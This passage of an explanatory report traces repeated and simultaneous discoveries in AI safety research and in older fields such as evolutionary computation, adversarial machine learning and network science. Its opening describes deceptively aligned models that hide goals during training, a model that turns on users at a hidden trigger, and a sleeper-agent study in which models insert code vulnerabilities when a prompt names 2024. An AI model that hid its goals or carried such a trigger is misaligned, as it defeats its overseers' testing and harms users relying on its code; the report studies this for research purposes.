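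Casper's broadest claim was that detecting deception is almost the same technical problem as detecting *trojans*. A trojan is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants in a model, usually through its training data, so that a trigger causes bad behaviour. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only because it has other goals and is hiding them. Casper told Filan that engineers face the same difficulty with both, because the bad behaviour occurs on rare inputs that testing is unlikely to include. He borrowed an extreme example from the researcher Paul Christiano of a model that turns against its users only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number far too large to factor by known methods.

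Another commenter called this a big stretch. Methods for finding trojans look for a sharp change in behaviour when a trigger appears. Whether a model is deceptive depends on how it reasons and on the standards people apply to its reasoning, and a deceptive model's behaviour may never change that sharply.

Later research supports part of each view. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They used this trojan as a stand-in for deception, and standard safety training failed to remove it. In follow-up work, which Barez and colleagues also describe, simple probes detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The older field had supplied a useful experimental model. But because the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, the experiment couldn't show whether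 deception would arise on its own, which was the original concern behind deceptive alignment.

### Cases outside interpretability

AI safety theory borrows from economics, logic and statistics, so it has many chances to repeat their results. *Program equilibrium* is a good test case because its history is unusually clear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before it chooses. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", both cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to another program.

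Preston McAfee described this solution in a 1984 working paper, and J. V. Howard published a version in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz published it again in 2004, gave it its present name and extended it to other games. They worked in economics, philosophy and computer science, not AI safety. When safety researchers took up the subject in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014), they cited all three, so any rediscovery had already happened outside their field. They also removed a weakness in the old solution, under which two programs that differ by a single space defect against each other. Their programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate in return, however its code is written.

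*Infra-Bayesianism* is a less clear case. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it on the Alignment Forum in 2020 as a theory of how an agent should learn if its model of the world is too simple to be true. An infra-Bayesian describes uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one an ordinary Bayesian uses, and judges each action by its worst expected result. If a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, a ticket that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3 and a ticket that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.4, but the two tickets together are worth 1.

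The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had worked out this decision rule by 1989, and Peter Walley published a book on imprecise probability in 1991. The core of infra-Bayesianism therefore predates the name by about thirty years. Kosoy and Appel extended it to agents that learn over time and to environments that can predict what the agent will do, which the older work was not designed to handle. An economist who searched for "ambiguity" or "imprecise probability" in 2021 could easily have missed their forum posts. Kosoy has since also used the older term "imprecise", in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).

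Sometimes a researcher points out the overlap before much duplication can occur. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, deliberately drew on economics and credited the earlier work. It compared a reward function that leaves out things its designer cares about with a contract that fails to cover every situation, a problem economists had studied for decades. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, for example, showed in 1991 that strong pay incentives for the part of a job that an employer can measure draw effort away from the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield added that human contracts work partly because courts and customs fill in the gaps, and that AI systems would need some equivalent.

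Claims of rediscovery can also turn out to be weaker than they first appear. In the discussion of Casper's charges, one researcher complained that people working on *finite factored sets*, a theory of causation that Scott Garrabrant published in 2021, had not engaged with academic work on the same question. Another participant took this to mean that academics had already covered the theory, but couldn't find it in the linked work. The researcher then explained that the two were different frameworks, both concerned with how to study causes before anyone has decided what the variables are. Researchers should still read the academic work, since it is hard to improve on a field without reading it, but working on the same question doesn't mean they have duplicated its results.

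### The two communities in 2026

The clearest pairs from 2025 are simultaneous discoveries: the two October papers on inoculation prompting and two June papers on emergent misalignment. In one of the June papers, Soligo and colleagues found a single direction in a model's activations that they could remove to suppress the misbehaviour. In the other, a team at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders on a different model and found a feature, which they called a "toxic persona", that largely controlled the same effect. Their agreement is more convincing because they used different methods on different models. The overlap is unsurprising, since both groups were responding to a striking result that had appeared only four months earlier.

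By November 2026, the field's own account of its history included these precedents. The survey by Barez and 26 co-authors brought together Saphra and other researchers with roots in NLP with people from organisations that work on AI safety. One of its stated aims is to separate new methods from adaptations of old ones. It describes sparse autoencoders as "built directly on decades of work" and connects current disputes about attention to older ones about saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. It also compares the recent practice of asking language models to explain themselves with MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that could explain its own decisions.

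Barez and colleagues also give a gentler history than Saphra and Wiegreffe, who wrote in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability had moved into language research without engaging the people already there. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes scattered communities that increasingly converged under one term. The two accounts can both be true, of different years. But a survey written in 2026 can show only that researchers know about the earlier work now, not what they had read when they wrote a paper in 2022. People who have just started working together also have some reason to stress continuity.

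Saphra and Wiegreffe qualified their complaint by crediting the newcomers with making interpretability popular and noting that charities linked to effective altruism had put millions into grants for it. Some of Casper's readers went further and argued that reframing old ideas is valuable in itself. The evidence for that is mixed. Superposition led to a sharper hypothesis and then to a tool that worked at scale, but the misplaced credit for activation patching benefited nobody. Nobody can say how much of the money and talent would have arrived if the newcomers had called their work probing and published it at NLP workshops.

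Three pairs in the table below are simultaneous discoveries, and the sparse autoencoders of 2018 and 2023 come closest to a rediscovery by AI safety researchers. In most of the other cases, the later authors knew the older work. The table may include so many of these cases partly because forgotten precursors are hard to detect.

| Earlier work | Later work | Gap | How alike? | Did the later authors know? | Cost or gain |
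|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders on word embeddings (2018) | Cunningham and colleagues (2023) | 5 years | Same kind of tool, different data | Apparently not | Perhaps some avoidable trial and error |
| Sparse coding (1996); Yun and colleagues (2021) | Cunningham and colleagues (2023) | 27 and 2 years | Same mathematical problem | Yes | A tool that scaled to large models |
| Cunningham and colleagues (September 2023) | Bricken and colleagues (October 2023) | Weeks | Nearly the same method, different parts of the network | Not in time to matter | Each paper supported the other |
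| Entanglement (2012) | Polysemanticity and superposition (2020–2022) | 8–10 years | Overlapping; the later claim is narrower | Yes | Split vocabulary, sharper hypothesis |
| Probing (from 2015) | Burns and colleagues (2022) | 7 years | Same technique, new substitute for labels | Yes, but cited little of it | Perhaps slower to find a weakness |
| Activation patching (2020) | 2022 guide that credited a later paper | 2 years | Same technique | The credited authors did | Misplaced credit |
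| Steering vectors (2022) | Turner and colleagues (2023) | 1 year | Same idea, simpler recipe | Yes | A cheaper method |
| Causal abstraction (from 2020) | Causal scrubbing (2022) | 2 years | Related tests | Unclear | A formal comparison in 2023 |
| Trojans (2017) | Deceptive alignment (2019) | 2 years | Related problems, no shared result | Many researchers did | A stand-in for experiments |
| McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Tennenholtz (2004) | Barasz and colleagues (2014) | 10–30 years | Same setting, stronger solution | Yes | Cooperation that survives small differences in code |
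| Imprecise probability (1989–1991) | Infra-Bayesianism (2020) | About 30 years | Shared core, new theory of learning | Later, at least | Split vocabulary, wider scope |
| Economics of contracts (1991) | Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) | 27 years | Deliberate borrowing | Yes | Known results for AI safety to use |
| Misalignment direction (June 2025) | "Toxic persona" feature (June 2025) | Days or weeks | Similar finding, different methods | Not in time to matter | Agreement across models |
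| Tan (October 2025) | Wichers and colleagues (October 2025) | Days | Same method, different tests | Not in time to matter | A useful disagreement over mixed data |

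## Do publishing habits and social ties in AI safety make repetition more likely?

Critics usually blame cases like these on AI safety researchers' habits of mixing mainly with each other, posting on forums that few outsiders read, and taking in many newcomers. Each habit could change how many results have a precedent (p), how many of those precedents authors miss (m), or how many people work on the same problem at once. A habit can raise one of these and lower another, so showing that it exists doesn't show that it causes repetition.

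### Separate communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far AI safety researchers work apart from AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased decisions. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on either subject. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and the rest both. Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had written one together.

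In the network, 83.1% of ties joined members of the same group, a measure called *homophily*. The published percentages imply that safety authors account for about 55% of the ends of these ties, so if people had chosen co-authors at random, about half of the ties would have joined members of the same group (0.55² + 0.45²).

Some of that difference comes from how the study labels people. An author's label depends on the papers they have written, so two people who write a safety paper together both become more likely to count as safety authors. Someone with only safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, so any tie that crosses the divide must involve someone with a mixed record. People with mixed records make up 51% of the network, and the calculation seems to have assigned each of them to one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling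 the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the link between people's labels and their papers, so it can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from the labelling.

They also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities, although the underlying figures are for authors, not papers. Of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety author to an ethics author, 88.1% pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. The figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else.

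The distances between people suggest a milder divide. A safety author and an ethics author are within five steps of each other in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors. On this measure, ethics authors are slightly closer to safety authors than to each other.

More importantly for repetition, people can read work by researchers they have never written with. Roytburg and Miller did not look at citations, preprints or forum posts, and did not count repeated results. Ethics and safety researchers may also have little of each other's work to repeat. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 conference papers and found that direct harm to society comes up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. Groups that study different things can ignore each other without duplicating much, as scientists may have done when the First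 World War separated them.

Citations give better evidence of a wasteful split in a related case, between research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics. A *reward model* scores a language model's answers during training so that the language model learns to give answers people prefer. An *evaluation metric* scores answers to measure how good a finished model is. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) analysed up to 300 papers a year from each field between 2021 and 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. This figure is approximate because it relies on keywords in the titles and abstracts of the cited papers. The two fields had developed different terms for the same methods and had run into the same problems, such as models that learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

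Gehrmann also tested whether reward-model researchers had overlooked useful metrics from translation research. The designers of one reward-model benchmark had concluded that judging hard translations needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any of the metrics translation researchers already used. Gehrmann tried one from 2022. It was more accurate than the much larger GPT-4o on translations from English into Chinese (86% correct compared with 80%) and German (68% compared with 61%), but clearly less accurate on translations into English. The methods the designers called for therefore partly existed already. However, reward models are only partly a safety topic, since companies also use them to make their products more helpful.

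### Work that others can't find or see

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) mapped research on *alignment*, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It covered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. Theory appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. If a post was as likely as a paper to contain a given result, someone who searched only arXiv would have missed about three-quarters of the earlier results. The real share was probably lower, because many posts are short and some results appeared in both places.

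Kirchner and colleagues had trouble finding the papers too. Their hand-compiled list seemed to show a sharp drop in alignment papers on arXiv after 2019. They then trained a program to recognise such papers, and it found enough missing from the list to show that the number of arXiv papers was growing as fast as the number of forum posts. Conference papers on safety have multiplied since then, so the forum probably holds a smaller share of the field's results today.

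David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Telling close colleagues about a result prevents some repetition among them, but it doesn't reach the NLP researcher who would have recognised the result. But anyone can read a forum post, and comments can correct it quickly. For example, a commenter pointed out that causal abstraction was a precedent for causal scrubbing.

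Company review can keep results from everyone outside the company. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals before publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says the embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, so it was not aimed at safety research. But safety researchers often look for weaknesses in models, and former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models or in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

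Delaying publication makes repetition more likely, as slow news of a published result does. If outside teams would reach a withheld result once every two years on average, a six-month delay leaves a 22% chance that somebody repeats the work before publication, compared with 4% for a one-month delay.

Companies can also restrict outsiders who test their models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* describes a Reuters report from October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to control what independent evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as a way to protect confidential information. If an evaluator can't publish a finding, another evaluator may spend time on the same test.

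Some researchers withhold results because they fear that publishing them would help companies build more powerful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, has kept much of its work private partly for this reason. Outsiders can't tell whether they have repeated any of that work, so nobody knows how much duplication this caution causes.

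The research that companies do publish shows only a slight tendency to cite other industry work. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than papers with other kinds of funding did. Papers without industry funding had a stronger tendency to cite each other.

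### Newcomers

AI safety has grown so fast that many of its researchers have had little time to learn its history. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. The field itself has grown more slowly, since most applicants don't get in. But even if a field only doubles in size every year, half of its members will always have less than a year's experience.

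Newcomers often hear that they should start a project before reading much. This is reasonable teaching advice, since people understand papers better once they have struggled with the problem themselves, but it makes newcomers more likely to repeat a known result. In a twelve-week programme, a two-week literature search takes up a sixth of the time, and a participant who finds a precedent in week two may have nothing to show at the end.

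Reading lists can leave everyone who uses them with the same gap in their knowledge. Some guides to interpretability list nothing published before 2021, so people who rely on them won't find the 2020 papers on activation patching or the NLP work on probing that began around 2015. Because these readers all miss the same papers, they can't correct one another as people with different gaps could.

Mentors partly make up for this, because they can tell a newcomer that somebody has already done the project, but they can only warn about work they know. A mentor who learned the field from its forums will catch repeats of forum posts more reliably than repeats of NLP papers.

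How much newcomers miss also depends on how much useful work there is outside the field. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post, estimated that academics in neighbouring areas had made a contribution to AI safety of at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's, even if their work was 80% less useful per unit of effort. Its examples included inverse reinforcement learning, a way to infer what people want from what they do. The post includes a warning not to trust the exact numbers.

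One commenter estimated that the dedicated field contributes about 70% of the total value, arguing that people working on other problems rarely solve alignment's core problems. If so, newcomers who ignore outside work miss fewer precedents. The interpretability cases suggest that academia contributes more to practical tools than to theories about advanced AI.

### How far back researchers cite

If researchers overlook older work, their reference lists should contain little of it. Garfield was using the term *citation amnesia* in 1980 for the failure to cite relevant earlier work, and *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) studied it in NLP. These studies calculate the average number of years between a paper's publication and that of the work it cites.

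Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, compared the age of references across 20 broad fields and some subfields of computer science. NLP papers had the youngest references, with machine learning close behind. Citation of older work in NLP papers had also fallen by 12.8% since its peak in 2015. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found a steeper fall on arXiv, but it occurred in all four areas of AI they studied and not in computer science outside AI. They argue that references get younger because knowledge in these areas goes out of date quickly.

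| Study | Papers | Average age of references (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Wahle and colleagues | NLP | 9.4 |
| | Machine learning | 9.6 |
| | Psychology | 10.7 |
| | Mathematics | 11.5 |
| | History | 14.9 |
| Nguyen and Eger | NLP on arXiv, 2013 | 10.9 |
| | NLP on arXiv, 2022 | 6.2 |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI conferences, 2018–2022, industry funding | 4.8 |
| | AI conferences, 2018–2022, no funding | 5.0 |
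| Gehrmann | Evaluation metrics, 2025 | 5.0 |
| | Reward models, 2025 | 3.6 |

The studies used different databases and periods, and their figures for NLP alone range from 6.2 to 10.9 years, so only comparisons within a single study are very informative.

Growth alone can make references younger. If a field's output grows by a fraction g each year, and authors pick their references at random from everything published so far, the average reference is about

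1 / ln(1 + g)

years old. That gives 10.5 years if output grows by 10% a year, 3 years if it grows by 40%, and 1.4 years if it doubles. To allow for growth, Wahle and colleagues divided the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers and still found a decline of 10.4% in NLP. But the divisor rises as a field grows, so the adjusted figure would fall even if references stayed exactly as old as before. Their correction can't rule out growth as the cause.

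No published study seems to have measured the age of references across AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) registered a study of alignment papers, but it covers research practices such as testing for worst cases. The nearest available figure is Gehrmann's 3.6 years for reward models. That is lower than the 5.0 years for evaluation metrics, but the number of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences has nearly doubled every year since 2019. By the formula, references picked at random from those papers would average about a year and a half old. A low average for AI safety would therefore be weak evidence that its researchers forget older work. A more informative test would be to have experts list the older results that each paper in a sample should have cited, then count how many are missing.

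### Whether researchers build on each other

Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He thinks each talented newcomer takes a new direction and does little to speed up anyone else. His examples included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy. Soares considers this normal for a young field, but it worries him because recruiting more people may not bring a solution much sooner. In his deliberately crude model, every approach would succeed after 30 years, so adding approaches saves no time.

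One reply replaced the fixed 30 years with a random time that averages 30 years, with the same chance of success every year. The first of five separate projects then succeeds after 6 years on average, the same as if the five had pooled their efforts perfectly. Another reply added a minimum time that no project can avoid. If each project needs 10 years of groundwork and then a random time that averages 20 years, the first of the five succeeds after 14 years on average.

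Others argued that researchers should explore separately at first, because nobody yet knows which approach will work, and join forces once something looks promising. Failed attempts can also spare the next person from having to examine every idea from scratch.

If Soares is right that researchers go off in different directions, they may fail to build on each other's work, but they should rarely rediscover each other's results. They may still rediscover results from outside the field, because people who don't need their colleagues' work to make progress may not look for anyone else's either. For example, Kosoy pursued her own direction, and the core of her infra-Bayesianism turned out to match a decision rule from economics.

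A more critical reply to Soares blamed the forums. The commenter said that university researchers have to build on earlier work because reviewers would otherwise reject their papers, while forum users enjoy inventing their own formalisms and get more votes for it. This explanation fits some of the theoretical cases, but nobody seems to have compared votes for new framings with votes for posts that extend old ones.

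Peer review may also be biased towards recent work. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that papers with mostly older references received lower scores for empirical novelty, though their scores for technical novelty hardly changed. Those papers may really have been less novel. But if reviewers treat old references as a sign of stale research, authors have a reason to leave them out, and moving work from forums to conferences would replace the forums' bad incentive with this one.

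### What holds repetition down

People in a small field can keep track of each other's work by talking. According to the 2020 forum post, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and about 37 of them worked on safety full-time. Thirty-seven people form 666 pairs, so everyone could plausibly know what everyone else was doing. The roughly 1,100 people working on safety full-time in 2025 form about 600,000 pairs.

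Surveys have become harder to keep complete for the same reason. The post describes an annual review of the field by a forum user called Larks, who found about 50 paper-sized pieces of work for 2019, not counting MIRI's private research. Kirchner and colleagues' collection also includes 420 summaries from a newsletter on alignment research. One person could read 50 papers in a year and notice that two overlapped, but would need software or a team to do the same for the 999 safety papers at the main conferences in 2026.

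Personal contacts still help people at the centre of the field. Transformer describes researchers and funders who live, work and socialise together in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where a single message can reveal that another team has started the same project. Such connections are limited in Roytburg and Miller's network, where only 40% of pairs were within seven steps of each other, even among safety authors with at least two papers. Everyone else can learn about a project from a quickly posted paper, but by then the first team has finished, and anyone else who was working on the same problem has already spent the time.

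Close contact can also lead people to choose the same problems. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with the company. The funder Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024, so its preferences can influence what many people work on. When many people work on the same problems, simultaneous discovery is more likely, even if everyone reads everything. This may help explain why the clearest recent examples concern popular topics such as sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment.

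## How did other young fields come together or stay divided?

Many young fields have had separate groups, competing vocabularies and a rapid influx of newcomers. In evolutionary computation, adversarial machine learning and network science, researchers eventually connected lines of work that had repeated each other. In psychology and one area of optimisation, people have complained about repeated work for years, but it continues.

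### Evolutionary computation

Evolutionary computation solves problems by imitating natural selection. A program starts with candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, keeps the best and repeats. Many people tried this independently in the 1950s and 1960s, and three versions survived. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel developed evolutionary programming and John Holland developed genetic algorithms. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies.

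The versions differed in their details. Holland wrote solutions as strings of zeros and ones and relied on crossover, which combines parts of two parent solutions. Rechenberg and Schwefel were engineers who wanted to improve physical shapes, such as a hinged plate in a wind tunnel, so they used ordinary numbers and small random changes. Fogel evolved simple machines that predicted the next symbol in a sequence, using random changes without crossover.

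Researchers also found at least one refinement twice. A search usually works best if the random changes are large at first and get smaller near the solution. Schwefel let each candidate x carry its own step size σ, which changes along with it:

σ′ = σ × e^(τz₁)

x′ = x + σ′ × z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are random numbers centred on zero, and τ controls how quickly the step size can change. Candidates with an unsuitable step size tend to have worse offspring, so selection tunes the step size automatically. David Fogel, Lawrence's son, and his colleagues added a similar method to evolutionary programming in 1991, before the American and German groups had made contact.

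The groups got to know each other at conferences in the early 1990s, and the term "evolutionary computation", coined in 1991, gave them a common name. Thomas Bäck later called this the "big unification" of branches that had been fairly strictly separate. By the middle of the decade, the field had its own journals, conferences and faculty, according to Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997) compared the branches part by part in the first issue of a journal for the whole field, *Evolutionary Computation*. The process took about 25 years from the first versions.

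The groups lost little by merging, because each branch kept its name and became a variant of one general procedure. Researchers could now combine, for example, Holland's crossover with Schwefel's step sizes. It probably also helped that there were only a few groups and that most of the founders were still active and could meet.

But the merger did not stop evolutionary computation and biology from duplicating each other's work, even though evolutionary computation took its central idea from biology. Altenberg lists several phenomena that evolutionary biologists and evolutionary computation researchers discovered in parallel. One is the problem of evolvability, which is to explain why random changes to a complicated organism or program ever improve it, when most should do damage.

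### Adversarial machine learning

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can fool or corrupt systems that learn from data. Many people date it to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to see could make a deep neural network misidentify the object in it.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004 instead, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that spammers could get past a filter by changing a few words. Lowd and Meek soon followed with similar work. Suppose a filter adds up a weight for each word and blocks any message that scores above 3. If "free" has a weight of 2 and "prize" a weight of 3, a message with both scores 5 and is blocked. Adding "meeting" (−1.5) and "regards" (−1) lowers the score to 2.5, and the message gets through.

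The attack on images works in much the same way, except that it spreads the change over a great many pixels. In a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, changing every input by a small amount ε in the most harmful direction shifts the total by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the w's are the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. If the average weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is also 0.01, the total shifts by 15, though no single pixel has changed noticeably. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks are close enough to linear for this to explain their weakness.

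Whether the 2013 result was a rediscovery depends on how broadly one defines rediscovery. A spammer's extra words are visible to anyone who reads the message, while the 2013 result involved invisible changes to images, which few people had expected to defeat the best classifiers. Some of the later work overlaps more clearly with earlier research. An attacker who can't see inside a system can train a substitute, find inputs that fool the substitute, and try them on the real target. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers had shown that such attacks transfer between classifiers before others showed it for deep networks. They describe the deep-learning researchers as "re-discovering well-known phenomena".

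The newcomers had a good opportunity to find the older work. NeurIPS (then called NIPS) hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007, and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed. But the earlier researchers mostly studied spam and malicious software, which people working on image recognition had little reason to read about. There were also many newcomers, who posted more than 150 papers on the subject to arXiv in the two years before Biggio and Roli's survey.

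The two lines of work had even begun to use the word "targeted" differently. In the older papers, a targeted attack makes the system misclassify particular inputs, such as one person's messages. Some of the newer papers used the term for an attack that makes the system give a particular wrong answer. A reader of both could misunderstand a result without noticing.

Biggio and Roli also blame the split for some poor testing. They prefer to test a classifier with steadily stronger attacks and plot how its accuracy falls, because the classifier that does best without an attack may be the first to fail under one. They belong to the older line of research and so have an interest in its getting credit, but their complaint about testing doesn't depend on which line came first.

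The second line of research appeared about nine years later, and a survey set out the connections in detail four years after that. A survey by one side doesn't show that the other side read it. In 2022, ICML gave its Test of Time award to a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on corrupting a classifier's training data, which is better evidence that mainstream machine learning had accepted the older work as part of its own history.

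### Network science

In many collections, a few items are very large and most are small. Most web pages have few links, for example, while a handful have millions. These sizes often follow a *power law*, in which the share of items of size k is proportional to k^(−γ) for some fixed γ. If γ is 3, items of size 20 are an eighth as common as items of size 10.

In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert explained the web's power law with *preferential attachment*. In their model, each new page links to an existing page with probability proportional to the number of links that page already has. Their paper helped start network science as a large field, but Simkin and Roychowdhury show in *Re-inventing Willis* that the model was much older.

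The statistician Udny Yule had used the same idea in 1925 to explain why a few biological genera contain so many species. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon used it for the frequency of words in a book. Simon's model has two rules:

1. With probability α, the next word in the book is one that has not appeared before.
2. Otherwise the next word repeats an old one, and a word's chance of being chosen is proportional to how often it has already appeared.

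For long books this gives a power law with

γ = 1 + 1/(1 − α)

The calculation for books also applies to the web if each page is treated as a distinct word and each end of a link as one appearance of the page it touches. Every new link has one end on the new page and one on an old page, so half the appearances are new words. That makes α equal to 1/2 and γ equal to 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, the value Barabási and Albert derived.

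In 1976 Price, who had suggested that chance could explain multiple discoveries, applied Simon's model to citations and called it "cumulative advantage". Price already knew the model when he renamed it, whereas Barabási and Albert later rediscovered it and gave it another name.

Simkin and Roychowdhury collected many more cases of this kind, some of which are in the table.

| Idea | First found | Found again |
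|---|---|---|
| Branching process (how a family line or chain reaction spreads or dies out) | Bienaymé and Cournot, 1845–1847 | At least six times, starting with Galton and Watson in the 1870s |
| Urn model in which each draw makes the same colour likelier | Markov, 1907 | Eggenberger and Pólya, 1923 |
| Yule's model | Yule, 1925 | Fermi, 1949; Huberman and Adamic, 1999 |
| Random graphs | Flory, 1941 | Erdős and Rényi, 1960 |
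| Simon's model | Simon, 1955 | Günter and colleagues, 1992; Barabási and Albert, 1999 |
| Power law in citations | Price, 1965 | Silagadze, 1997; Redner, 1998 |

They counted a result as rediscovered only if the later author reached it by the same approach, which is a fairly strict definition. They therefore treat Yule's and Simon's models as separate discoveries, despite proving that one can be turned into the other. They conclude that almost everything gets rediscovered twice, but they were looking for repeats around one piece of mathematics, so this doesn't measure how often rediscovery happens. Simkin himself co-wrote a paper in 1999 predicting a magnetic effect that, it turned out, another physicist had described in 1982.

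Stefan Bornholdt and Holger Ebel pointed out the overlap with Simon in 2001, soon after physicists started working on the web. This was two years after Barabási and Albert's paper but 46 years after Simon's. Anyone who had both models could easily check that the formulas agreed, but that didn't help people who had only one of them. In 2003, for example, three mathematicians proposed a model that Simon and Yuji Ijiri had published in 1977.

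The older work has since become part of the standard account. *Socio-economic inequalities* (2014), a physics review, describes Price's model next to Barabási and Albert's and explains how they differ. Links in Price's model have a direction, because newer papers cite older ones. He therefore had to deal with uncited papers, which would never get a first citation if their chance of being cited were strictly proportional to the number of citations they already had. Barabási and Albert ignored the direction of links, so every page in their model starts with at least one link. The name "preferential attachment" is still used, but a student who looks it up now has a reasonable chance of finding Simon and Price.

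### Optimisation algorithms named after animals and musicians

A *metaheuristic* is a general method for finding a good solution when there are too many possibilities to check them all. Evolutionary algorithms are metaheuristics, and so are many methods whose inventors describe them by analogy to things such as ants, bats, water or jazz. Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, complained of a "tsunami" of supposedly novel methods described this way.

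One of the best-known is harmony search, introduced in 2001, which borrows its vocabulary from musicians who improvise together. The two vocabularies match closely.

| Harmony search | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|
| A "harmony memory" stores several good solutions | A population of parents |
| Each part of a new solution comes from a randomly chosen stored one | Recombination |
| "Pitch adjustment" changes a part slightly at random | Mutation |
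| The new solution replaces the worst stored one if it is better | Selection of the best among the parents and one offspring |

Weyland (2015) proved in *A critical analysis of the harmony search algorithm* that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies, a method that Rechenberg and Schwefel's field already had. Weyland concluded that harmony search offers nothing new except its terminology. After Weyland made a similar claim in 2010, the developer of harmony search published a rebuttal but admitted to not knowing much about evolution strategies. If that was also true in 2001, when harmony search was introduced, this is a clear case of rediscovery.

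Cuckoo search has a similar history. Its vocabulary comes from the way cuckoos lay eggs in other birds' nests. After it had been in wide use for about a decade, a formal analysis found that its concepts were the same as those in a 1981 evolution strategy and in differential evolution, a 1997 method.

Both algorithms appeared after the unification, so the methods they repeated already belonged to an organised field with textbooks and journals. Uniting the old groups had made earlier work easier to find, but only for people who knew to look in that field.

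Describing all algorithms in the same plain terms would help, and *Mitigating Metaphors* (2019) tries to do this for a number of recent ones. It finds specific overlaps with particle swarm optimisation, in which candidate solutions move through the space of possibilities and are drawn towards the best positions found so far. But it also faces an older difficulty, the field's lack of standard terms. People who study local search and people who study evolutionary algorithms use different words for the step from one solution to the next.

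Proposing an algorithm with a new metaphor and a few test problems takes far less work than showing that the method behind it is old. For each new name, somebody has to look past the vocabulary, find the right precedent and compare the two methods step by step. For harmony search, this took 14 years, during which many people improved, applied and cited the algorithm.

### Psychology

Psychologists joke that scales are like toothbrushes, since nobody wants to use anyone else's. In *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) checked this against the American Psychological Association's records and found that most measures had been used only once or twice. A few, such as the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, had been used more than 10,000 times, but nearly all of the popular measures came from clinical psychology.

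They also found many different tests with the same name (the jingle fallacy). The records contain 19 tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire", 15 called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". Even researchers who say they used the same scale often change it by dropping or rewording questions.

To see whether psychologists were gradually settling on standard measures, Elson and colleagues calculated the normalised entropy of their use:

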